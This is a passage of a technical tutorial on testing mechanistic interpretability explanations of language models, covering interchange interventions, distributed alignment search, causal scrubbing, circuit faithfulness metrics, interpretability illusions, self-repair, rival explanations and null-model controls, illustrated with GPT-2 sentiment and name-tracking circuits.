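In a small enough domain, researchers can check every exchange. *Causal Abstraction* describes a network that takes two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 exchanges for each of the two intermediate variables, and 531,441 exchanges of both at once. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them. Geiger and colleagues had set the weights by hand to follow the algorithm, so the example illustrates the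 definition rather than a discovery about a trained model. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually accept an approximate abstraction with a high IIA.

An IIA also needs a baseline. If the base and the source are random film prompts, half the pairs have the same sentiment, and the algorithm predicts no change for them. A component with no role in the answer would score 50%. In GPT-2 small, swapping the value along the sentiment direction between prompts of opposite sentiment switched 58.3% of predictions. Adding an equal number of same-sentiment pairs would raise the score to about 79% if none of those answers changed, but it would not strengthen the evidence.

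### Learning where a variable is

The match between variables and activations can be wrong even when the algorithm is right. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two neurons:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ \qquad\qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

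The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then checks whether both are 1. Suppose $h_1$ holds the first variable, and we replace that variable's value on the base input (0, 1) with its value on the source input (1, 1). Both of the algorithm's variables are now 1, so it outputs "true". The network has $h_1 = 0.60$ from the source and $h_2 = 0.94$ from the base, a total of 1.54, so it outputs "false".

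The algorithm is correct, but its variables lie along directions that mix the two neurons. Rotating the coordinates by 20 degrees recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly, and every exchange then gives the predicted answer. With the wrong match, exchanging $h_1$ still gives the predicted answer for 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source, an IIA of 94%, so a high IIA doesn't guarantee that the match is correct.

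Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method Tigges and colleagues used as one of their five ways to find the sentiment direction, learns the rotation:

1. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions for each variable.
2. The method rotates the activations of a base and a source, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates back.
3. The network completes its run from the altered activations.
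4. The method compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error, over many pairs.

Only the rotation changes during this training. The network and the algorithm stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues trained a network to compare two pairs, with random vectors in place of shapes. Using DAS, they found a match in the first layer for the two "is this pair equal?" variables, with an IIA of 100%. A search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 60%. They also tested a rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and leaves the comparisons to the end. It solves the task equally well, but its IIA never rose above 55%, where 50% is chance. These scores come from the same data that trained the rotations, so a test on new pairs would be more convincing.

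In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". In layer 9, a variable for "the first word implies the second" had an IIA of 100%. But the same dimensions could be split into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. So the network at that layer stored the two words, from which it could work out the relation, rather than the relation itself. A comparable check for the sentiment variable would be to test whether the stored value represents "positive" or the particular word "incredible".

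Because distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for whatever changes the output, it needs a control. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks with random weights. Interchange intervention accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A researcher who uses DAS on GPT-2 should therefore also run it on an untrained copy of the same size.

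The number of dimensions also affects the result. *Boundless DAS*, a variant introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number by giving each rotated dimension a weight between 0 and 1. In the sentiment study, subspaces with more dimensions did worse on real reviews, so a better fit on the template isn't a good enough reason to add dimensions.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test one or two variables at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a whole description at once. If the description is right, any two activations that are equivalent under it should be interchangeable. The method makes all the exchanges that the description permits and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

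For the sentiment algorithm, the procedure would be:

1. Pick a reference prompt, such as the one with "incredible" and "enjoyed".
2. Start at the output and list the variables it depends on, here $a$, $v$ and $s$.
3. For each variable, choose a different prompt in which it has the same value. The adjective's vector might come from a prompt with "fantastic", the verb's from one with "loved", and the stored value from a third positive prompt.
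4. Work backwards in the same way. The stored value itself depends on an adjective and a verb, so compute it from vectors taken from further positive prompts.
5. For everything the description leaves out, use activations from random prompts, whether positive or negative.
6. Run the model with these mixed activations, record how well it does, and average over many repetitions.

Redwood Research prefers to replace the activations of the parts of the model that a description omits with activations from other prompts, rather than with zeros or averages. Omitting a part means claiming only that its activity carries no information relevant to the task, and the model may still need some normal activity there. Zeros remove that activity too, so using them tests a different claim.

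The first test used a small transformer trained to decide whether a string of brackets is balanced. Redwood Research proposed that two heads check for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and for an opening bracket at the start. A third head checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. The score was the share of performance recovered, measured by the loss $L$:

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled labels}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled labels}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

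| Description | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Three heads, plus how the first two get their information | 88% |
| Three heads, plus how the third gets its information | 84% |
| Three heads, plus both explanations | 72% |

Testing the full description combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. Redwood Research concluded that the description was roughly right but wrong in some details. Scores fall as the description becomes more specific, because each added detail allows more activations to be exchanged. A vague description can therefore score higher than a precise one, so ranking descriptions by score is misleading unless the ranking also considers how much each one specifies.

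The second test was on induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". In the usual account of a two-layer model, a first-layer head records which token came before each position. A second-layer head then attends to a position just after an earlier copy of the current token, and copies the token there. On web text where induction is often useful, this description recovered only 35% of the performance.

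Three changes to the description raised the score to 86%. The revised version lets the second-layer head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and lets the head's query and value include the first layer's output at the current token. It also gives a separate role to three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of that token. The simple account describes part of the mechanism but leaves out most of what matters for performance on this text.

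Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two labels that always apply to the same inputs. In the film template, "the adjective was positive" and "the verb was positive" permit the same exchanges for the value at "movie". The method can distinguish them only if the description also specifies which word supplies that value. Causal scrubbing is also hard to apply to graded variables, because it exchanges activations only between inputs with exactly equal values. If sentiment were graded, with "good" at 0.6 and "superb" at 0.9, few prompts would match, and the researcher would have to group similar values.

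Buck Shlegeris, who worked on causal scrubbing, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research. He thinks nobody has yet produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. Another participant in the same discussion had applied causal scrubbing to the circular algorithm for modular addition and found that the algorithm held up quite well.

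### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Many studies identify a circuit without giving a rule for every step, so researchers also need tests that apply to a set of components. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for their name-tracking circuit. Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the circuit, $F$ the average logit difference, and $C \setminus K$ the circuit after ablating a set of components $K$.

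| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$ |
| Completeness | $F(C \setminus K)$ is close to $F(M \setminus K)$ for every set $K$ in the circuit |
| Minimality | For each component in $C$, there is some $K$ for which removing that component as well changes $F(C \setminus K)$ substantially |

The whole model automatically passes the tests for faithfulness and completeness, so they are informative only for a circuit that is much smaller. The minimality test can be run on a component with others already removed, because a backup head may matter only once the main heads are gone. The name-tracking circuit failed the completeness test. It has 26 heads, so there are about 67 million possible sets $K$ of heads to remove, and a search can miss the set for which the circuit and the model differ most.

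Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced this search with statistical tests. Their three strict tests treat the circuit as ideal until the data show otherwise:

- **Equivalence:** on random prompts, the circuit should outperform the model about half the time, within 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** after ablation of the circuit, the rest of the model's performance should bear no relation to the original model's.
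- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that converts a written program into a transformer, so the correct circuit was known. The others included a circuit for completing Python documentation and one in GPT-2 small for completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

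| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name tracking | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Equivalence is an odd standard because it counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing any of the strict tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, since Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a fault.

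Shi and colleagues therefore added looser tests that compare each circuit with random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so the original researchers had clearly found connections that matter for that behaviour. But the circuits also included many unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the name-tracking circuit and about 50% from the later-year circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

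In one of the looser tests, ablating the entire model unexpectedly did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, for both GPT-2 circuits. This happened when the replacement values came from similar prompts, but not when they were zeros.

### How the choice of ablation affects the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how much such choices matter. A researcher has to decide which units to ablate, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and what to replace them with. The researcher also has to decide which token positions to include, whether to destroy or restore information, and whether to alter the circuit or the rest of the model. Miller et al. compared seven published studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

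They then varied the choices for the name-tracking circuit, whose reported faithfulness was 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Ablating connections at specific positions best matches the original description of the circuit, and it gave a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Scores fell when the ablation used values from individual prompts instead of averages, or when it covered every token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the wrong name.

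The faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging happens before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives $2.25/2.5 = 90\%$. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives $(75\% + 150\%)/2 = 112.5\%$. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real circuit, and also found that faithfulness varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can hide large errors in both directions, so they recommend reporting the worst cases too.

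The correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. One Tracr model computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero removes the positions and breaks the computation, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement. An earlier comparison used the zero-ablation circuit to grade search methods that replaced values with those from other inputs, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the circuit and the methods, and had every method score connections, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

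The sentiment algorithm describes how GPT-2 chooses between praise and criticism. Exchanging component values between positive and negative prompts tests this directly. Setting components to zero also disrupts whatever makes the model predict an adjective after "is", which the algorithm's three steps don't try to explain. A faithfulness score for this algorithm should therefore come from exchanges, and anyone reporting it needs to specify the prompts and the formula.

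### Benchmarks for the methods

Researchers can check a search method more directly on models whose mechanism they already know. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits. It starts from Tracr programs and trains networks so that interchange interventions have the effects those programs predict. The paper introduces a stricter version of this training because an earlier version failed to produce the intended circuits.

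*InterpBench* then compared several ways of finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time from the output backwards, identified the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can switch off. ACDC did about as well as a faster method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients. Failure on the benchmark counts against a method, but success doesn't show that it would work on GPT-2, because each benchmark model performs only one small task and a language model performs many at once.

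The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in 2025, scores methods on language models in two tracks. In the circuit track, entrants rank a model's components or submit circuits of several sizes. The score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method does well if even its small circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. In the variable track, entrants submit a location in the model and a function that extracts a variable from it. The organisers change the variable and check whether the output changes as expected.

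In the first results, methods that estimate each component's effect or learn which components to keep did best at finding circuits. DAS did best at finding variables. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to split activations into many rarely active features, did no better than individual neurons. The comparison somewhat favours DAS, because DAS uses the proposed algorithm to guide its search and sparse autoencoders don't.

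A competition at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2025 also used the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two in the variable track (Arad and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Combining methods worked well for circuits. For example, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, took the average, minimum or maximum of several methods' scores for each connection. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that filtering out components with unstable effects also helped.

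The gains in the variable track came from functions that can bend the activation space as well as rotate it. A more flexible function may find variables that don't lie along a straight direction, but it can also fit a variable that the model doesn't use. With entries from only one team, it is too early to tell how much of the improvement reflects better explanations. A shared benchmark makes methods comparable by using the same ablation and measure for all of them, but their ranking might change with a different ablation.

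### A test plan for the sentiment algorithm

For the film template, each part of the algorithm predicts the result of a particular exchange. In the table, the base prompt is positive and, unless otherwise noted, the source is negative.

| Part of the algorithm | Intervention | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up sentiment | Exchange the value along the sentiment direction in the adjective's and verb's embeddings | The answer switches | Little effect here, but a large effect from the same exchange at those words in a later layer |
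| Store it at "movie" | Exchange what heads 6.4, 7.1 and 7.5 write there, and hold the words' own vectors | $d$ falls by $2w_s$, and a positive source has no effect | No more effect than exchanging other heads, or an equal effect from a positive source |
| Read it at "is" | Exchange the outputs of the six reading heads at "is", then separately those of all other heads there | The reading heads reverse the answer, and the others have no effect | The other heads account for much of the change |
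| Combine the words | Take only the verb's value from the negative prompt | $d = w_a - w_v$ | A consistently different value, such as the one for the adjective alone |

The researcher should decide how much error is acceptable before running the tests. Existing results already rule out a perfect match, since patching the nine-head circuit at the emotional words moved the logit difference only 75% of the way to a full reversal. Setting the threshold at 75% after seeing that result would not test whether the circuit is complete.

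Every exchange along the sentiment direction needs a control along random directions that changes the activations by the same amount. For exchanges of whole heads, the control is to exchange the same number of other heads from the same layers.

Prompts with new wording can test whether the algorithm extends beyond the prompts that suggested it. The easiest test uses adjectives and verbs that were not used to find the direction or the weights. A harder test changes the topic, as in "The soup was delicious, I loved it. Verdict: The soup is". If the three storing heads do nothing at the second "soup", the algorithm could still be right about films, but its domain would have to exclude other topics.

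Testing an intervention on unrelated tasks can show whether it damages the model more generally. For example, exchanging the value along the sentiment direction in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" shouldn't make GPT-2 small prefer "John" over "Mary". If it did, either the direction would carry more than sentiment, or the exchange would disrupt the model too much for the result to be interpretable.

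After the separate tests, causal scrubbing could compare the full algorithm with a shorter one that has no storage step. The shorter algorithm allows values at "movie" to be replaced with values from random prompts, including negative ones. If it recovered as much performance as the full algorithm, the model wouldn't need the stored sentiment for these prompts. The other two steps, the look-up and the direct reading of the words, could still be correct.

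## How a wrong description can pass the tests

The sentiment algorithm could pass every test in this plan and still be wrong. An intervention can produce the predicted answer by a route the model doesn't normally use, and removing a component can hide how much it contributes. A different algorithm may pass the same tests. With a flexible enough method, even an untrained network can appear to follow the algorithm.

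### Directions that create the effect they seem to find

A patch along a direction can change the answer only if the value along that direction differs between the two prompts and changing that value affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts of the network.

Suppose a component has two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$. On positive reviews $h_1$ is +1 and on negative ones it is −1, but no later component reads it. On every review $h_2$ is 0, although later components would favour "great" if it rose. This component plays no part in the answer. Now patch from a positive review, with activations (1, 0), into a negative one, with activations (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

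$$(-1, 0) + \left[\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} - \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\right]\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0, 1)$$

The patch raised $h_2$ from 0 to 1, so the model moves towards "great". The reviews differed in $h_1$, which Makelov and colleagues call causally disconnected, but the effect came from $h_2$, which they call dormant. No review produces the activations $(h_1, h_2) = (0, 1)$.

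Two controls expose the error. Copying the whole component from the positive review gives (1, 0), so $h_2$ stays at 0 and the answer doesn't change. Removing the disconnected part of the direction leaves only $h_2$, which is the same on both reviews, so patching again leaves the answer unchanged.

This can happen in the MLPs of GPT-2 small because each one compresses the activations of 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the name-tracking task to find a direction meant to represent which name came first, then patched it to make the model prefer the wrong name. They did this in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows the percentage fall in logit difference; at 100%, the model no longer prefers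 either name.

| What the patch replaced | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction passes both controls. In the MLP, by contrast, most of the effect depends on activity that does not affect the MLP's output, and copying all of the MLP's activity slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion because everything earlier layers write at a position passes through it.

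Wu, Geiger and colleagues, a group that includes several of DAS's developers, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that removing the disconnected part can also reject a sound direction. Their example is a toy network from Makelov et al.'s paper, which copies an input $x$ to its output through three hidden units with values $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit clearly carries the signal. Patching that unit from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. After the disconnected part of the unit's direction is removed, the same patch raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the original change. The control fails here because the output depends on a mixture of the second and third units, and the third unit's direction only partly overlaps with that mixture.

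Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream patch. They regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own. In another experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may fit only that pair. The name-tracking experiment avoids this problem because its test sentences used new names and templates.

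The toy network weakens the case for one control, but it doesn't explain why copying the entire MLP had no useful effect. The MLP might contain two representations of name order that normally cancel out; Makelov and colleagues raise this possibility but think it unlikely. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that searching for a direction creates the effect. A test that patches along a learned direction should therefore also patch the whole component for comparison.

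The sentiment directions of Tigges and colleagues are in the residual stream, which lowers the risk. Still, the direction from DAS switched about three times as many real reviews as the mean difference did. A dormant activation has the same average on positive and negative text, so the mean difference can't include it and its result is safer evidence. Patching the whole residual stream at the same places would help show how much of the gap between the two directions is genuine.

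### Self-repair

Ablation can also lead to the opposite mistake, making an important component look minor. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensates. This happens even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training and might have explained the compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same behaviour for single attention heads on ordinary training text, although the compensation is incomplete and varies a lot. The backup heads in the name-tracking circuit are another example.

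*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that the compensating parts are already active in the normal run, although they look like spare parts that switch on after a failure. The paper calls them counterweights because they oppose the main component until its signal disappears.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a counterweight responds to the head by subtracting 1.5. Ablating the head removes its 3 and also stops the counterweight from subtracting 1.5, so the logit difference falls by only 1.5, even though no other component has switched on to compensate. The ablation correctly measures the head's net effect but understates what the head writes by half.

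A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a spare part, so Ahmad and colleagues changed the main component in steps. Their scale, the dose $\lambda$, is +1 at the component's normal value, −1 at its value on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. The contribution of a later component $r$ should then follow a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

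A counterweight has a negative slope $\gamma_r$. A spare part's response would stay flat until the main signal was weak enough, then rise abruptly.

The test used true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation in contributions at two other doses, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's name-tracking circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

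This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but the team chose the 81 directions because their weights favour or suppress words about truth. Counterweights may be less common elsewhere. The response also follows a straight line only between the two natural values and levels off beyond them.

The scale also shows why different ablations disagree. Setting a neuron to zero doesn't remove the information about which statement is true. If a neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, the halfway point is 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −4, which is four times as strong as exchanging the two values. On the false statement, where lower values are normal, the same zero gives a dose of +4 and exaggerates the original signal.

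Researchers could test the sentiment heads with the same method, gradually moving the output of heads 7.1 and 7.5 from its positive to its negative value while measuring what the other heads contribute. As a second check, they could ablate suspected backups together with the main heads. Any counterweights they find belong in the description, because the answer depends on them in every normal run.

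### Many explanations of one small network

Several descriptions may pass the tests even when every intervention works as intended. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines this in a network small enough to search thoroughly. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

There are many ways to compute XOR. One algorithm checks whether at least one of the inputs A and B is true and whether both are, then answers "true" if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Another checks for "A without B" and for "B without A", and answers "true" if either check succeeds. The outputs are identical but the intermediate variables differ, so interventions should in principle distinguish the algorithms.

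One of the team's two searches started from circuits. They listed every possible sub-network, tested each one by deleting the rest of the network, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with each neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete readings each, or 45,543 in total.

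They started with two candidate algorithms and tried to match each one's variables to every group of neurons. They counted a match only if all interchange interventions gave the predicted output. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) identified neither the algorithm nor its location. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states formally that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions does not by itself determine where the network represents each variable.

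The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

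Many of the explanations in these totals may be near-duplicates, because a circuit with one idle connection added counts as another circuit. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so testing on them rules out few explanations. But the totals also miss some explanations, because the search for circuit readings left out variables spread over several neurons.

The number of explanations also fell when the team trained a network of fixed size on several logic gates at once. It fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off. A language model handles a huge number of tasks with the same weights, so each task may have fewer rival explanations. Nobody has shown this, and the redundancy in GPT-2's name-tracking circuit suggests that at least some rival explanations remain.

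### Matching any algorithm to any network

The XOR search considered only individual neurons and groups of neurons. DAS is more flexible because it can rotate the activations, and researchers could go further by allowing curved, non-linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

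- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Informally, a flexible enough map can assign each prompt whatever value the algorithm requires, because every prompt produces different activations. After an exchange, the map can translate the result into activations that lead to the predicted answer. The map itself is then carrying out the algorithm, so the match is no evidence of how the network normally reaches its answer.

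The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple name-tracking algorithm with a single variable for the order of the names. Using a non-linear map, they matched it perfectly to randomly initialised Pythia models, and less accurately to trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task.

The non-linear map failed when the training and test sentences used different names, which exposed some of this overfitting. Testing on new sentences with familiar names is not enough, because the perfect scores also came from held-out examples.

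Restricting the map to linear functions makes the claim informative again. This assumes that the model represents each variable along one or more directions, so the map can select and rotate activations but can't compute much itself. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their scores over the course of the model's training roughly followed its ability at the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so a linear map may still learn part of the answer.

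The evidence that language models represent variables linearly is incomplete. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can use plainly non-linear representations, though as of August 2025 there was no known example of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable this way. Researchers who assume linearity might therefore miss a real variable, but without that assumption they can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't use.

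Linearity alone does not rule out false matches either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that correctly writes "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". The model also represents whether the subject is a man or a woman. A linear map can join the direction for gender to the direction for number, so that exchanging "man" for "woman" makes the model continue "The woman next to the counter" with "are". This result would wrongly suggest that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

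The error resembles the subspace illusion, but here the direction that changes the output is active in normal use, and the two directions concern different concepts. Such features were found in pretrained models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

A deliberately false algorithm is therefore a useful control. For the film template, the false rule could be "the answer is positive if the adjective begins with a vowel", tested on adjectives chosen so that first letter and sentiment are unrelated. If DAS can find a direction that makes this rule appear true, its success with the sentiment rule is weak evidence that the model uses that rule.

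### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, citing sentiment as one example.

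The paper replaced the weights of the language model BERT with random numbers and ran film reviews through it. Some activation patterns correlated with the reviews' sentiment, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted it better than chance, even though the random network had learned nothing about sentiment. The network probably still gave each word a distinctive vector, from which a classifier could learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews.

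Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove the weak correlations, but it doesn't solve the problem with the classifier. To address that problem, the paper compared the trained BERT with 100 randomly initialised copies, using 1,000 sentences. Classifiers on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers on the random copies. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but this experiment couldn't show what training had added.

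*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check on sparse autoencoders. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature an autoencoder finds, and score the description by whether it helps a model recognise where the feature is active. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. The features of the random versions scored about as well as those of the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a word received fresh random noise in place of its usual vector.

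The descriptions of random networks may be correct because, as Heap and colleagues point out, a random network still preserves some structure in its input, which an autoencoder may describe accurately. A feature that responds only to the word "river" is easy to describe, but the description reveals little about learned computation. Counting the distinct tokens that activate each feature did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, while features in the random models responded to only one or a few throughout.

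#### Null models and uncertainty

The remedy that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes is to run the whole analysis on null models, versions of the network that lack the mechanism in question. If $T$ is the score on the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores on $B$ null models, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores} \ge T}{B + 1}$$

For example, if 3 of 100 random networks score at least as well as the real one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

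The choice of null model determines what the test can rule out. Fully random weights show whether training matters at all. Randomising one block of layers shows whether that block matters, and a partly trained model can show whether the mechanism was present before the model learned the task. Shuffling the sentiment labels tests whether the method would find a pattern in arbitrary labels. Several of these controls need little computation and no retraining, so they are practical even for large models.

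The paper also recommends that researchers report how uncertain their results are. They usually give IIA as a single number, although it comes from a limited sample of prompt pairs and often from a search with a random starting point. In the sentiment study, for example, the DAS direction switched 53.5% of reviews in a sample of 460 pairs. If those pairs are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 58%. It would probably be wider if it also included variation between searches and between templates.

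Comparison with null models can't distinguish between two algorithms that both fit a trained network. Each of the perfect XOR algorithms might easily fit the trained network better than it fits a random one. For such cases, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one arbitrarily.

### Whether the algorithm has to be unique

If researchers want to use an explanation to predict or control a model, having several correct ones may not be a problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate using different quantities and still get the same predictions. But on a realist view, the network runs one particular algorithm, and researchers aim to find it. They then need evidence that rules out the alternatives, which a high score for one candidate doesn't provide.

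Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help. In the small networks, many incompatible circuits remain after selecting for both accuracy and small size, and it is hard to justify rejecting a completely different mechanism only because it uses one more neuron.

Some explanations pass the same tests but differ on interventions that nobody has tried yet, so further experiments can separate them. For example, one algorithm might add the sentiment of the adjective and the verb, while another uses only the stronger of the two. They give the same answers on many prompts, but not when the researcher changes only the weaker sentiment. Other explanations may agree on every intervention that the researcher considers relevant. The choice between them is then a matter of convenience, unless a broader set of interventions reveals a difference.

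Because different algorithms can pass the same tests, one good match doesn't show that researchers have found "the" algorithm. They can still claim that an algorithm predicts the model's behaviour under stated interventions, and they can make firmer claims about whatever is common to all the explanations that pass. For the film template, any description that fits the patching results must have sentiment travel from the emotional words to the final "is", largely along one direction.

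## Translating small transformers into programs

Intervention tests check an algorithm that somebody has already proposed, so they can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. Another approach is to derive the program from the weights. This requires a programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do, because a language like Python allows steps that have no counterpart in the network.

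### A language with the limits of a transformer

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed such a language and called it RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per token. A program starts with the tokens and their positions, called `indices`, and computes new variables with three kinds of operation:

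- `select` compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, such as containing the same token. It corresponds to an attention pattern.
- `aggregate` averages a variable over the marked positions. Together with `select`, it corresponds to an attention head.
- Per-position operations, such as adding two variables, treat each token separately, as an MLP does.

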